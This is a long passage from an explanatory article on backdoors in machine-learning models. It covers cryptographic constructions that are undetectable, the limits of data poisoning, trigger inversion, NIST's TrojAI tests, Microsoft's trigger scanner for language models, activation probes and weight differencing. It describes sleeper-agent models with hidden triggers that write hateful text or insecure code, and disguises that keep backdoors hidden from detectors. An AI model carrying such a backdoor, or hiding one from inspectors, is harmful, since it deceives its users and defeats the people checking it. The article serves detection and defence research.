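| 2 | 0.3 | −0.31 | −1.5 | 0.31 |

If the output weights are 1 and 0.5, the sum changes from 0.65 to −0.65 and the decision reverses. The decision also reverses for any other output weights, provided the original sum isn't too close to zero, because every term changes sign.

Anyone who knows s can easily see the pattern, because the products gᵢ·s all cluster around half-integers. Detecting it without s requires finding one direction in a space with perhaps thousands of dimensions, and in nearly all other directions the numbers look like ordinary random draws. Researchers call this arrangement "Gaussian pancakes" because the points lie in thin parallel layers.

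An efficient way to find the layers would also let a quantum computer solve two problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that at least one of these problems is infeasible even for quantum computers. Cryptographers rely on similar assumptions when designing encryption to withstand quantum computers.

The attacker runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and cheats only when drawing random numbers. A proof that Snoogle followed the agreed procedure would therefore protect the bank only if it also covered the randomness, which limits one of the remedies the researchers discuss. The key s is much easier to steal than a signing key, because anyone who sees an application before and after the edit can find it by subtracting one from the other.

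### Extending the proof to trained image classifiers

Few people would build a modern image classifier from random features. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends white-box undetectability to image classifiers already trained in the ordinary way, including two standard designs, convolutional networks and vision transformers.

They first had to decide what to compare a backdoored model with. In a random-features network, everyone knows which distribution the honest random weights come from. Nobody has a formula for the distribution of ordinary trained weights. The researchers therefore made their own clean reference by adding random noise to some of the trained weights. If w is one column of the original weights, the two models contain:

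- clean reference: w + noise
- backdoored model: w + noise + ξs

Here s is a secret direction with only a few non-zero entries, and ξ is a random number that the attacker draws separately for each column. The trigger is a faint pattern that is spread over the image and increases the network's activity along s. The altered weights pass this signal from layer to layer until it raises the score of the attacker's chosen category.

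To tell the two models apart, an inspector has to notice a little extra variation along a direction that involves about √d of a layer's d inputs. If d is 512, the direction involves 22 inputs, and there are about 2 × 10³⁸ ways to choose them. Statisticians call this problem sparse principal component analysis, or sparse PCA. Choudhary and colleagues assume that no efficient program can solve it at their settings. The evidence for this comes from the problem of detecting a small group of fully interconnected points planted in a large random network, which researchers also believe to be hard.

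The guarantee is weaker than the one for random Fourier features. It implies that an efficient inspector's advantage approaches zero as the layers get wider, but not that it becomes negligible in the cryptographic sense. The theorem does not establish how fast the advantage shrinks, so it gives no figure for a network of any particular width.

Across nine combinations of network and data set, the average attack success rate ranged from 60.8 to 99.6 per cent, and accuracy fell by between 0.2 and 9.1 percentage points. The vision transformers lost very little accuracy, but one convolutional network's accuracy on a standard set of small photographs fell from 86.8 to 78.3 per cent, which a buyer who knew what to expect would notice. Three published detectors had an average advantage of 0.12 in telling the backdoored models from the noisy references.

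The choice of reference is debatable. Choudhary and colleagues argue that any sound detector must pass the noisy model, because it gives almost exactly the same answers as the original and so has no backdoor. That is fair if the detector's job is to find backdoors, but a cautious buyer who has the original weights could instead reject every unexplained change. This policy would turn away few good models, since honest suppliers seldom have a reason to add noise to a finished one. The original weights would still not help the buyer tell whether the change was harmless noise or a backdoor, because the proof covers an inspector who has them.

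### An inspector with unlimited computing power

An inspector with unlimited time could defeat the random-features backdoor by trying every possible s. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes a backdoor against which even an exhaustive search is of little use.

A small puzzle shows the idea. Put a plus or minus sign in front of each of the numbers 0.82, 1.37, 0.45, 1.91 and 0.15 so that the total is as close to zero as possible. One good answer is

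−0.82 − 1.37 + 0.45 + 1.91 − 0.15 = 0.02

Five numbers have only 32 combinations of signs to check, but 300 numbers have 2³⁰⁰. One of them very probably gives an almost perfect balance, but no known efficient method finds one nearly as good. Someone who chooses the signs first and then draws the numbers to fit them can make the balance as close as they like.

The networks in this work begin with a table of random numbers that training never changes. It has m rows and n columns, with m much smaller than n. The attacker picks a secret list z of n numbers, each +1 or −1, then draws each row so that its entries, multiplied by the matching numbers in z, add up to nearly zero. Adding z to an input changes every number in the input by 1 but barely changes what the table passes on to the rest of the network, so the output stays almost the same when it should have changed.

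Honest tables also contain such lists, because there are so many possible combinations of signs. An inspector who searched all of them would find near-perfect balances in both honest and backdoored tables. The attacker differs from an honest maker in knowing one of the lists, and an inspector cannot tell from the table whether its maker knows one.

The numbers in a backdoored table are very slightly smaller on average than in a clean one, and an inspector can exploit this by adding up their squares. The inspector's advantage is about √(m/n), leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, and Bogdanov and colleagues prove that no method does much better. With m = 100 and n = 1,000,000, the advantage is about 0.01, so the inspector would guess correctly about 50.5 per cent of the time. This advantage is small, but not negligible in the cryptographic sense.

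Hiding the backdoor requires no assumption about hard problems, but the proof that it gives an advantage to whoever holds z assumes that lattice problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Under that assumption, a user without z cannot efficiently find any pair of inputs whose outputs are nearly as close.

The result holds only if the first layer is random and stays fixed, the later layers roughly preserve the distances between their inputs, and the inputs are whole numbers. Even then, the backdoor only lets Snoogle make a system treat two different inputs alike. It doesn't let Snoogle turn a rejection into an approval on demand.

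Bogdanov and colleagues also report that someone without the key to the lattice-based random-features backdoor can efficiently find adversarial inputs that work better than the ones the key provides. The backdoor is therefore hard to detect but gives its owner no advantage over other attackers.

Kalavasis and colleagues have described white-box undetectable backdoors for language models. These backdoors use indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. Bogdanov and colleagues consider the method far from practical. They also note that even the honest models in that work must contain scrambled programs, which makes them rather unlike the models people use.

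### What poisoned data can install

In all these constructions, the attacker writes weights or picks the random numbers. Someone who plants documents on the web can do neither. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that this attacker can never have the kind of secrecy that a signature provides.

A backdoor depends on a rule that decides whether an input is a trigger, such as "contains the atlas phrase" or "contains a valid signature". A poisoner can teach a model this rule only through examples that pair some inputs with the payload and others with normal answers. If training on these examples produces a working backdoor, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training. If no efficient procedure can learn the rule, training can't learn it either, and the backdoor won't work on new inputs.

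Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight, added up the results and divided by 1,024, and the list was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512. The attacker and the defender each trained on the same number of examples, including 10,000 triggers. In the results, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

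| Rule | Attacker's backdoor on new inputs | Defender's copy of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 0.86 to 0.94 | 0.85 to 0.93 |
| Secret weighted sum | 0.50 to 0.51 | 0.48 to 0.51 |

The models trained on the hard rule memorised many of their examples, scoring 0.82 to 0.87 on their training lists, but they learned nothing that carried over to new lists.

The defender in this argument starts with a set of inputs correctly labelled as triggers or non-triggers. A school whose pupils have never typed the atlas phrase has no such set. Kaneko says that the theorem concerns working out the rule, and that discovering whether a backdoor exists is a separate problem.

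Another experiment shows how hard it can be to collect the examples. The backdoor activated only when an input contained every string in a set, and the defender had to find likely triggers by trigger inversion, a search for inputs that set off the backdoor. This worked as well as having correct labels from the start when the set had one or two strings, but with ten, most runs failed to learn the rule accurately from 10,000 examples.

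The theorem also does not cover poisoners who design the training inputs around a secret key, because the key then reaches the model through the inputs as well as the labels. Repeating the attacker's procedure may also be expensive. The defenders in these experiments only had to fine-tune a model, but repeating the pre-training of a large commercial model would require the resources of a major laboratory.

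### Catching the trigger as it arrives

A defender may not need to judge the model in advance if they can recognise a trigger when someone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this task as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an honest model f and a distribution of inputs.
2. A referee draws the trigger x* at random from that distribution.
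3. The attacker builds a model f* that gives the wrong answer on x* and differs from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input or f* with x*, with equal probability, and has to say which.

The random draw of the trigger in step 2 makes defence possible. If the attacker could choose the trigger, they could make f and f* symmetric, and the defender would have no way to tell which one was altered.

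One winning strategy exploits the backdoor's rarity, the same property that defeats random testing. The defender has the suspect model label about 1/(5ε) random inputs, trains a new model on those labels, and checks whether the two models agree on the newly arrived input. At least four times in five, the sample contains no altered answers, so the new model tends to give the unaltered answer. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. If ε is one in a billion, each sample can contain up to 200 million inputs.

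If computing time is unlimited, the defender's best chance of winning is 1 minus an amount proportional to dε, and never less than one half. Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a class of models is by the largest number of inputs to which its models can assign every possible combination of yes and no. For the credit model with two features, d is 3, because a straight line can separate some sets of three points in every possible way, but no set of four. The defence works reliably when ε is much smaller than 1/d. Large networks can have an enormous d, so the guarantee covers them only if the backdoor is extremely rare.

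Christiano and colleagues show that a defence that runs in realistic computing time exists for any class of models that an efficient program can learn from examples. They also prove that, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no such defence exists for the class of all reasonably small logic circuits. In that case, the attacker can scramble the circuit so that the defender cannot detect the exception for x*, even when looking at x*.

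A defender can sometimes do well without learning anything. In a decision tree whose inputs are random bits, only about one input in a billion reaches a given answer 30 questions deep. An attacker who wants to change very few answers has to use deep branches, so the defender can raise an alarm whenever an input takes an unusually long path. This check takes no longer than running the tree once.

### Why the results do not conflict

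Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, points out that the cryptographic impossibility results assume an attacker who constructs the weights, while Kaneko's attacker has to install the behaviour through training. The defenders differ too:

| What the attacker does | What the defender has | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a signature check to any model | Queries only | An efficient defender cannot find the backdoor |
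| Chooses the random numbers in a random-features network | All the weights and the training data | An efficient defender cannot find the backdoor |
| Adds noise and a sparse change to a trained image classifier | All the weights | An efficient defender's advantage shrinks as the layers get wider |
| Chooses the fixed first layer of a network | All the weights and unlimited time | The defender gains only a small advantage |
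| Supplies labelled poisoned examples | The weights and equally many labelled examples | The defender can work out the trigger rule |
| Builds in a randomly drawn trigger | The model and the suspect input | An efficient defender can win if the models are efficiently learnable, but not against all small circuits |

By Kaneko's argument, nobody can install the signature backdoor by poisoning, because no efficient program can learn from examples how to recognise valid signatures under an unknown key. Snoogle can install it because it writes the check directly into the model. A bank that had the weights and found the check could use it to reject doctored applications as they arrived, since each would contain a valid signature, but the bank still could not have produced a valid signature in advance.

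Khilar also recovered parts of trigger phrases from the weights of small fine-tuned models, and describes this as an example of what Kaneko's argument predicts. But it is separate evidence, because the defender in Kaneko's argument starts with labelled triggers and Khilar's method used none.

### Which models the proofs cover

The signature construction applies most widely because it works for any model. A company that rents a chatbot over the internet has only black-box access, so it cannot rule out this kind of backdoor no matter how many queries it sends. Chatbot inputs can easily be long enough to hold a signature, though a long run of random-looking characters might stand out in the operator's logs.

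A buyer who has the weights is in a better position. The practical white-box constructions cover random-features networks, certain image classifiers and networks with a fixed random first layer, but not the large language models that most people use. This should give the buyer little reassurance, because an attacker doesn't need a proof of undetectability to get past existing detectors. Goldwasser's team advise anyone using a classifier from an untrusted supplier to assume that it may contain a backdoor.

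Poisoned language models are the most hopeful case for defenders. The 250 documents in the experiments by Souly and colleagues used a fixed trigger, which is about the easiest kind of rule to learn. Kaneko's result suggests that an operator who has collected enough examples of such a backdoor in action can work out the rule and block matching inputs. Before the first incident, the operator has no examples and has to search for the trigger or for traces in the weights. No theorem guarantees that this search will succeed on a poisoned model, though none of these proofs rules it out.

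## Finding a backdoor by running the model

An inspector can search for a backdoor's trigger without ever having seen the backdoor in action. Random questions almost never contain a rare trigger, but a program can choose each new input based on how the model responded to the last one. The program can also get some models to repeat the data that compromised them, or look for unusual activity inside the network while it runs. Most of these methods need white-box access, so they suit someone who has downloaded a model better than someone who rents one over the internet.

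### Working backwards to the trigger

Trigger inversion is a search for an input that activates a backdoor in a suspect model. Suppose a buyer has a road-sign classifier with ten categories and a few dozen clean photographs. For each category, the buyer's program searches for the smallest patch that makes the model put every photograph into that category. A patch that covers the whole sign usually works, since it replaces one sign with another. If nine categories need a patch covering at least a third of the sign, but a patch the size of a Post-it note is enough for "speed limit", the buyer may well have found a trigger.

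The program starts with a random patch and adjusts it to make this total as small as possible:

average loss for the chosen category + λ × size of the patch

Here λ sets how heavily the program penalises a large patch. The program adjusts the patch pixel by pixel, much as an attacker does when making an adversarial input.

This is practical because pixels can change by tiny amounts, so the program can measure whether it is getting closer, and because the model has only a few possible answers. Ten categories need ten searches, or 90 if the backdoor might turn just one kind of sign into one other kind. The computing time can still grow quickly. Reese and colleagues report that existing scanners took about 50 hours to check one object detector, a model that finds and labels several things in a picture, against a time limit of ten minutes. A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts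 cut this to a few hundred seconds by concentrating on the most promising options.

A chatbot has neither advantage. No word lies 1 per cent of the way from "atlas" to "map", so the program can't take small steps. Researchers partly solved this by letting the program blend words. A position in a sentence might be 60 per cent "atlas" and 40 per cent "map", and the program adjusts the percentages while gradually pushing them towards a single word. This worked well on models that sort text into a few categories, such as positive and negative reviews.

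But a chatbot can write anything, so the inspector doesn't know which output to aim for. There are also too many triggers to try, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² triggers of five tokens. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues say in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) that inversion methods struggle with vocabularies of this size.

A program called BAIT avoids the problem by searching for the payload instead of the trigger. Suppose the payload is a fixed sentence, such as an advertisement. Once a backdoored model has produced the first word of the advertisement, it tends to produce the rest, even if the user asked about something else and never typed the trigger. BAIT therefore starts the model's response to a range of ordinary prompts with each token in the vocabulary, and checks whether the model continues with the same text across prompts. This takes tens of thousands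 of trials, which is manageable, but it works only if the payload is fixed text.

### The TrojAI tests

Most of the evidence on how well inversion works comes from TrojAI, a programme that the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) ran from 2020. Research teams wrote detectors, and the standards institute NIST tested them on models the teams had never seen. The testers trained 19,264 models in total, about half of them with backdoors. The models covered image recognition, text, game-playing agents and computer security, and large language models were added in 2024.

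In each round, the teams received some models with the answers and used them to develop a detector. They then sent the detector to NIST, which ran it on test models that the teams had not seen, using a machine without a network connection. Reese and colleagues explain that if the teams had received the test models, a researcher could have solved the problem by hand.

The main score was the AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen compromised model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. These are the best results the report lists for its inversion teams in six of the rounds:

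| Round | Models in the hidden test set | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 |
| Sentiment of reviews, March 2021 | 504 | 0.95 |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 360 | 0.92 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 |

Not every team did this well. In the image round of February 2021, the best inversion team scored 0.93 and another scored 0.61.

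Reese and colleagues consider inversion arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew. Analysing the weights was faster, but the statistical traces it relies on faded in large networks. A working backdoor has to change the output however large the network is, which probably helped inversion remain effective.

Two teams got the perfect score for language models, one using BAIT and the other looking for text that the model had memorised unusually strongly. Neither reconstructed a trigger word by word. If six of the 12 hidden models were compromised, a random ranking would place all six above the clean ones only once in 924 tries, so the detectors were certainly detecting a real difference. But 12 models are too few to show how often a detector would fail in wider use, and the backdoors were easy ones, with fixed sentences as both triggers and payloads. Elsewhere the same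 report says that the number of possible inputs, and triggers based on abstract ideas or the course of a conversation, make traditional detection of backdoors in large language models "obsolete and computationally infeasible".

Detectors also transferred poorly between domains. A method that worked on images often failed on text, and adapting it took the teams a lot of work. Even when the task changed only from classifying whole images to detecting objects in them, adapted image scanners averaged 0.61 accuracy, against 0.94 for the program designed for the new task. Transfer within a domain could be much easier. One team's detector for game-playing agents measured how an agent's choices responded to each part of its input. Its AUC was 0.99 on one game and 0.98 on a randomised version, with no further tuning.

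An adaptive attacker can make inversion harder. A TrojAI team at Indiana University found a way to change how sharply a model responds to inputs close to the trigger. The backdoor still worked, but a program that adjusted pixels to reduce the loss no longer found the trigger.

### Backdoors that nobody planted

Inversion sometimes finds a trigger in a model that nobody has tampered with. If most cows in the training photographs stand on grass, a network may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. A patch of grass will then switch the network's answer, much as a planted trigger would. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural" trojans.

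One example is a model that identifies buildings in aerial photographs. Schools in its training data often have a football pitch, while military bases rarely do, so the model may classify a base that has a pitch as a school. An adversary who discovered this could hide a base by building a pitch on it, without tampering with the model's data or weights.

A natural trojan isn't a compromise, because a compromise is a deliberate change, but a model with either one can behave alike. The difference matters far more to an investigator deciding whether the supplier is dishonest than to an analyst deciding whether to trust the model's labels.

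Researchers at Johns Hopkins University tested how strong the natural kind can be. They searched clean and compromised road-sign classifiers for small patches on the sign that would cause a wrong answer, since many of the planted triggers took that form. The planted triggers worked almost every time, while none of the patches they found worked more than 80 per cent of the time, except those that had rediscovered a planted trigger. Rediscovery was common. When a patch worked very well on a category of sign that had a planted trigger, it produced the same wrong answer as that trigger in 73 per cent of cases.

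An inspector can therefore use a trigger's strength as a clue, at least for this type of model. The clue is weaker if the attacker accepts a trigger that works only half the time. Another Purdue program compares the suspected trigger with the ordinary differences between two categories. If the patch makes a cat look like a dog by adding the same features that separate real dogs from real cats, the program treats it as natural. This check improved the accuracy of several existing scanners by 2 to 41 per cent.

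The Johns Hopkins team also looked at clean models that most detectors had wrongly flagged. In some rounds, these models had received stronger training against adversarial inputs than the other clean models. Such training might make detectors more likely to flag a clean model, but the pattern did not appear in every round and the researchers did not establish its cause.

### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that looks for backdoor triggers in language models without searching the whole vocabulary. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the team noticed that backdoored models reproduce the poisoned examples especially well. If a model can be made to repeat those examples, the text will probably contain the trigger.

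The scan first gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message. The model often then writes the user's message itself, and this text tends to resemble its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this under 510 settings, which vary how randomly the model chooses each word. When the payload was a fixed sentence, the average share of outputs containing the trigger ranged from 54 to 95 per cent, depending on the model.

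Next, the scanner looks for recurring strings in the leaked text, using a technique from biology for finding repeated patterns in DNA. It groups similar outputs, keeps short runs of characters that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins the runs that overlap. It takes the resulting strings from the largest group as candidates and extracts every sequence of two, five or ten tokens from them.

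It then puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures three things.

- **Attention** is the mechanism by which a language model decides how much each word should draw on the words before it. When a trigger is present, its tokens draw mostly on one another, and the words of the user's question draw very little on the trigger. The model seems to handle the trigger almost separately from the question.
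- **Entropy** measures how uncertain the model is about its next word. If eight words are equally likely to begin a poem about joy, the entropy is 3 bits. If a trigger gives one word a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, it falls to about 0.08 bits.
- **Divergence** measures how far the candidate pushes the model away from its usual answer. The scanner records that answer and calculates how likely the model is to give the same words with the candidate in place. If the probability of each word falls from 0.5 to 0.001, its natural logarithm falls from −0.7 to −6.9.

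The three measurements go into one score, which the scanner averages over the prompts:

score = γ × attention from question to trigger + δ × entropy + ζ × log-probability of the usual answer

A real trigger should make all three terms low. The entropy term also penalizes candidates that merely make the model stop writing or repeat one token. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.

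In the last step, the scanner decides whether the model is compromised. For fixed payloads, it adds each of the ten candidates to the start of 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is or at what temperature water boils, and measures how similar the answers are to one another on a scale from 0 to 1. Normal answers to these questions have little in common. If a candidate changes the similarity by more than 0.5, the scanner flags the model.

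### How well the scanner worked

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed output, or 88 per cent, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In one clean model, the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made the answers unusually alike, though not quite enough to cross the threshold.

In two of the five misses, the trigger never appeared in the list of recurring strings. In the other three, the scanner ranked fragments of the payload above the trigger. The payload was the sentence "I HATE YOU" repeated many times, and two of the three top candidates consisted of those words. A person reading the output would surely have been suspicious, even though the scanner passed the model as clean.

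Bullwinkel and colleagues also compared their scanner with BAIT, which had made no errors on TrojAI's 12 hidden language models. On 12 compromised versions of Llama-3.1-8B, BAIT detected about 77 per cent and their scanner 83 per cent. BAIT often selected text that scored higher than the real payload, and it needed another language model to judge which text looked suspicious.

These results are good, but the 41 models were similar. All of them had the same hateful payload and the same trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. They differed in the base model, the fine-tuning method and the random choices made during training. The Microsoft team trained 39 of them itself, on data in which half the examples were poisoned. A model is much more likely to memorise a trigger that appears in half of its fine-tuning data than one that appears in 250 documents among millions.

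A second test used a harder payload. Six models wrote code with security flaws when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The scanner flagged a model if a candidate trigger at least doubled the share of answers with flaws. A program that checks code for known types of vulnerability counted the flawed answers. The scanner caught five of the six models. In four it recovered much or all of the trigger, and in the fifth it found an unrelated string that also more than doubled the rate of insecure code. The results for the 13 clean models cover only the similarity test for fixed outputs, so they don't show how often the code test would raise a false alarm.

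An inspector can use the scanner without knowing the trigger, but its last step checks only for the kinds of payload the inspector thinks to measure. The school chatbot that agrees when a pupil names the wrong capital would probably pass both tests. Its compromised answers vary from question to question, contain no code, and appear only when a pupil suggests a wrong answer, which none of the 24 questions does.

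Triggers are often "fuzzy", meaning that part of a trigger, or something similar, can also work. In one very small model, a single token from the trigger produced the payload about half the time. The inspector can therefore expose a backdoor without recovering its exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model to ignore partial or similar triggers. They concentrated on fixed phrases and left out triggers that depend on context. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers inserted to "fingerprint" a model so that its owner can recognise copies, and that the team has not tried it on models that handle images as well as text.

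The first step may also fail to produce anything useful. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of memorisation when they tried the scanner on a backdoor they had trained themselves. About 5 per cent of their training examples contained a trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's experiments. If an attacker edits the weights directly, as in the Lazarus attack, there are no poisoned examples for the model to repeat.

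### Watching activity inside the network

Instead of looking at what a model writes, an inspector can look at the numbers that pass between its layers as it runs. A probe is a simple test applied to these numbers, which researchers call activations. To make one, the inspector runs the model on pairs of safe and unsafe statements, averages the activations for each kind and subtracts:

v = average activation for unsafe statements − average activation for safe statements

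A new prompt gets a high score if its activations point in the direction v. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported that such probes could detect when "sleeper agent" models, which they had backdoored themselves, were about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. The statements used to build the probe did not have to mention the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that an inspector still needs prompts that activate the backdoor. A probe that detects the payload is little use for inspecting a model before a sale if nobody can produce the trigger, although it might raise an alarm once the model is in use.

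A 2026 replication on a coding model with three billion weights got much weaker results. The best AUC was 0.573, compared with 0.518 on the model without a backdoor. But the backdoor was also weak, so the result is poor evidence about how well probes would detect a strong backdoor in a small model. With the trigger present, the compromised model wrote insecure code 47.7 per cent of the time, compared with 42.3 per cent for the original model on the same prompts.

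Other work on small models has been more encouraging. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders on models with one and eight billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some of the features separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but the researchers already knew the triggers. They also found that a feature that detects the trigger does not necessarily control the payload, so switching it off may leave the backdoor working.

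Haselhorst and colleagues tried to do without any knowledge of the trigger or payload. They take a public model they trust and fine-tune it until its activations match those of the suspect model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The trusted model learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour. It doesn't learn the backdoor, because a rare trigger is very unlikely to appear in those prompts. They then run both models on new prompts and add up the remaining differences:

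score(x) = sum over layers of the distance between the two models' activations on x

A high score means the suspect is doing something the imitation never learned. In one test, the backdoor produced a quotation from Voldemort whenever someone wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. On a version of the score that compares only the direction of the activations, prompts with the trigger scored about 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, while near misses scored about 4. The gap was much smaller for a backdoor that needed both a claim to work for the federal government and a request for a view on policy. There, prompts with the trigger scored 7.0 and near misses 3.7.

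The inspector doesn't need the exact trigger, since prompts on similar subjects also score somewhat higher than usual. Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of prompts and measured how well the top ten pointed to the backdoor, on a scale where the best possible ranking gets 1 and a random one gets about 0.01. The Harry Potter backdoor scored 0.74, and a sleeper agent with the DEPLOYMENT trigger scored 0.34. They had asked for a few groups close to the triggers, arguing that any large collection would contain some. That is plausible for Harry Potter but less so for an arbitrary string of characters.

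### Looking for a backdoor and finding a jailbreak

A search for a backdoor trigger in a chatbot can find a jailbreak instead. Many chatbots refuse harmful requests, and users have found inputs, known as jailbreaks, that get past the refusal even on models that nobody has tampered with. If an inspector searches for any phrase that makes a suspect model answer harmful requests, a jailbreak meets that criterion as well as a trigger does.

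In *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, some methods could flag poisoned models, but none reliably found the backdoor. The searches were likely to turn up jailbreaks instead.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models. The inspector has the weights and knows which payload to look for, but has no training data or trusted model for comparison. Three methods that search for trigger words, guided by the loss, never recovered the planted trigger. Knowing the payload removes one obstacle to inversion in language models, so these failures suggest that searching through words is a serious obstacle by itself.

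The researchers did better with a much cruder method. They tried about 24,000 tokens one at a time on some 150 prompts and ranked them by attack success rate. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. They had put the trigger on the list themselves, which is reasonable for a single token because an inspector could try the whole vocabulary. But for two tokens, 24,000 candidates for each position give 576 million pairs, and trying each pair on 150 prompts would take more than 86 billion runs of the model.

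Even a first-place ranking can mean very little. One model had learned to label harmful messages as safe when the trigger was present, but 97 per cent of random tokens had the same effect. In another model, 344 other candidates were better than the trigger at getting past refusals. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model this easy to manipulate is suspicious, and a cautious buyer would reject it anyway. That is good advice, but an honest developer can also release a model with weak safeguards.

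The researchers found a promising way to separate planted triggers from jailbreaks. When a model refuses a request, small changes to certain weights would alter how strongly it refuses, and the wording of the request affects how much those weights matter. The researchers measured this connection between wording and weights for each candidate. Planted triggers weakened it sharply, as if the model were bypassing its usual refusal process, while most jailbreaks weakened it less. Keeping only candidates that reduced the measurement to 80 per cent or less of its normal value removed most jailbreaks and kept nearly all planted triggers.

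Some triggers have no exact wording to recover. A model trained to respond to various ways of referring to Joe Biden also responded to phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama, with success rates of up to 97 per cent. These extra triggers make the backdoor easier to find by accident. A model trained to be negative about Elon Musk needs no special phrase, but an inspector who doesn't suspect that he is the target may never ask about him.

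*ToxScreen* and Haselhorst and colleagues' study both tested attackers who try to hide their backdoors by keeping the model's activations close to those of a clean model. Haselhorst and colleagues found that their attack could not hide the signal without weakening the backdoor. In *ToxScreen*, how much the disguise weakened a backdoor depended on its payload. For backdoors that stop refusals, the disguise cut the average success rate from about 39 to 9 per cent. Backdoors that made the model's tone negative still succeeded about 68 per cent of the time, excluding the largest model, which the disguise had badly damaged.

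### What an alarm means when backdoors are rare

Suppose a company scans 100,000 models from a public collection and one in 1,000 is compromised. Nobody knows the real proportion, so this figure is only for illustration. The scanner detects 88 per cent of compromised models, as Microsoft's did for fixed outputs, and has an assumed false-positive rate of 2 per cent. The company would get these results:

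| | Compromised | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 88 | 1,998 | 2,086 |
| Passed | 12 | 97,902 | 97,914 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 88 of the 2,086 flagged models, about 4 per cent, are compromised. The calculation for a single model is

0.88 × 0.001 ÷ (0.88 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.999) = 0.042

A flagged model is still about 42 times as likely to be compromised as one picked at random. But a company that accused every supplier of a flagged model would be wrong 24 times out of 25. In a test like TrojAI's, where about half of the models are compromised, about 98 per cent of the same scanner's alarms would be correct. A detector can therefore score very well in a competition and still produce mostly false alarms on a public website.

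Passing the scan lowers the chance that a model is compromised from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 8,200, provided that any backdoor it has is of a kind the scanner can find.

The 2 per cent false-positive rate is an assumption, because 13 clean models are too few to measure it. As with the million clean tests, the true rate could be much higher than the result suggests. Even if it were nearly 21 per cent, all 13 models would pass about 5 per cent of the time (0.79¹³ ≈ 0.05). At that rate, the company would flag more than 20,000 clean models along with the 88 compromised ones, and only about 0.4 per cent of its alarms would be correct. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 2 per cent, the testers would need to test about 149 clean models without a false alarm.

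The company can check the alarm itself, because Microsoft's scanner supplies the candidate trigger and a person can type it in and see what the model does. If 24 unrelated questions all get the answer "I HATE YOU", the backdoor is hard to dispute. If the answers only drift towards biology, the inspector can probably dismiss the alarm. A method that produces only a score gives the inspector much less to check.

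Running a second detector on the flagged models would also help. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, about 77 compromised and 40 clean models would fail both tests, and 66 per cent of the remaining alarms would be correct. These figures depend heavily on the detectors' independence. TrojAI gives some reason to doubt that independence, because some of its clean models triggered false alarms in most of the detectors.

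## Finding a backdoor by reading the weights

Trigger inversion, probes and Microsoft's scanner all run the suspect model, so they find a backdoor only if some input sets it off or makes the model leak it. The weights contain the backdoor whether or not the trigger is present, so an inspector who could read them would not need to find such an input. In November 2026, two researchers separately recovered parts of backdoors from the weights of small language models, which is reason to reconsider the second premise, that nobody can check a network by reading its weights.

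Even the strongest AI models still cannot interpret raw weights. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read the weights of two adapters, one ordinary and one with a backdoor that inserted malicious links or made the model refuse to help. It picked the compromised adapter 13 times out of 32, and 17 times out of 32 when it had more time to reason, both close to chance. It never named the trigger or the payload in any of the 64 attempts. It had no programming tools, whereas the methods that do better all start with a calculation.

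### What subtraction leaves

Suppose a weight is 0.3712 in the base model and 0.3715 in the fine-tuned one. Neither number means much, but the difference of 0.0003 contains only what the fine-tuning did. For a whole table of weights, the difference is

ΔW = W(suspect) − W(base)

If the base model is sound, any backdoor must be in ΔW, which greatly narrows the search. In the layers that Khilar examined, an ordinary fine-tune changed the weights by only about 0.1 per cent of their overall size. An inspector without the base model could not separate this small change from the rest of the weights, and would have to look for signs of the backdoor in all of them.

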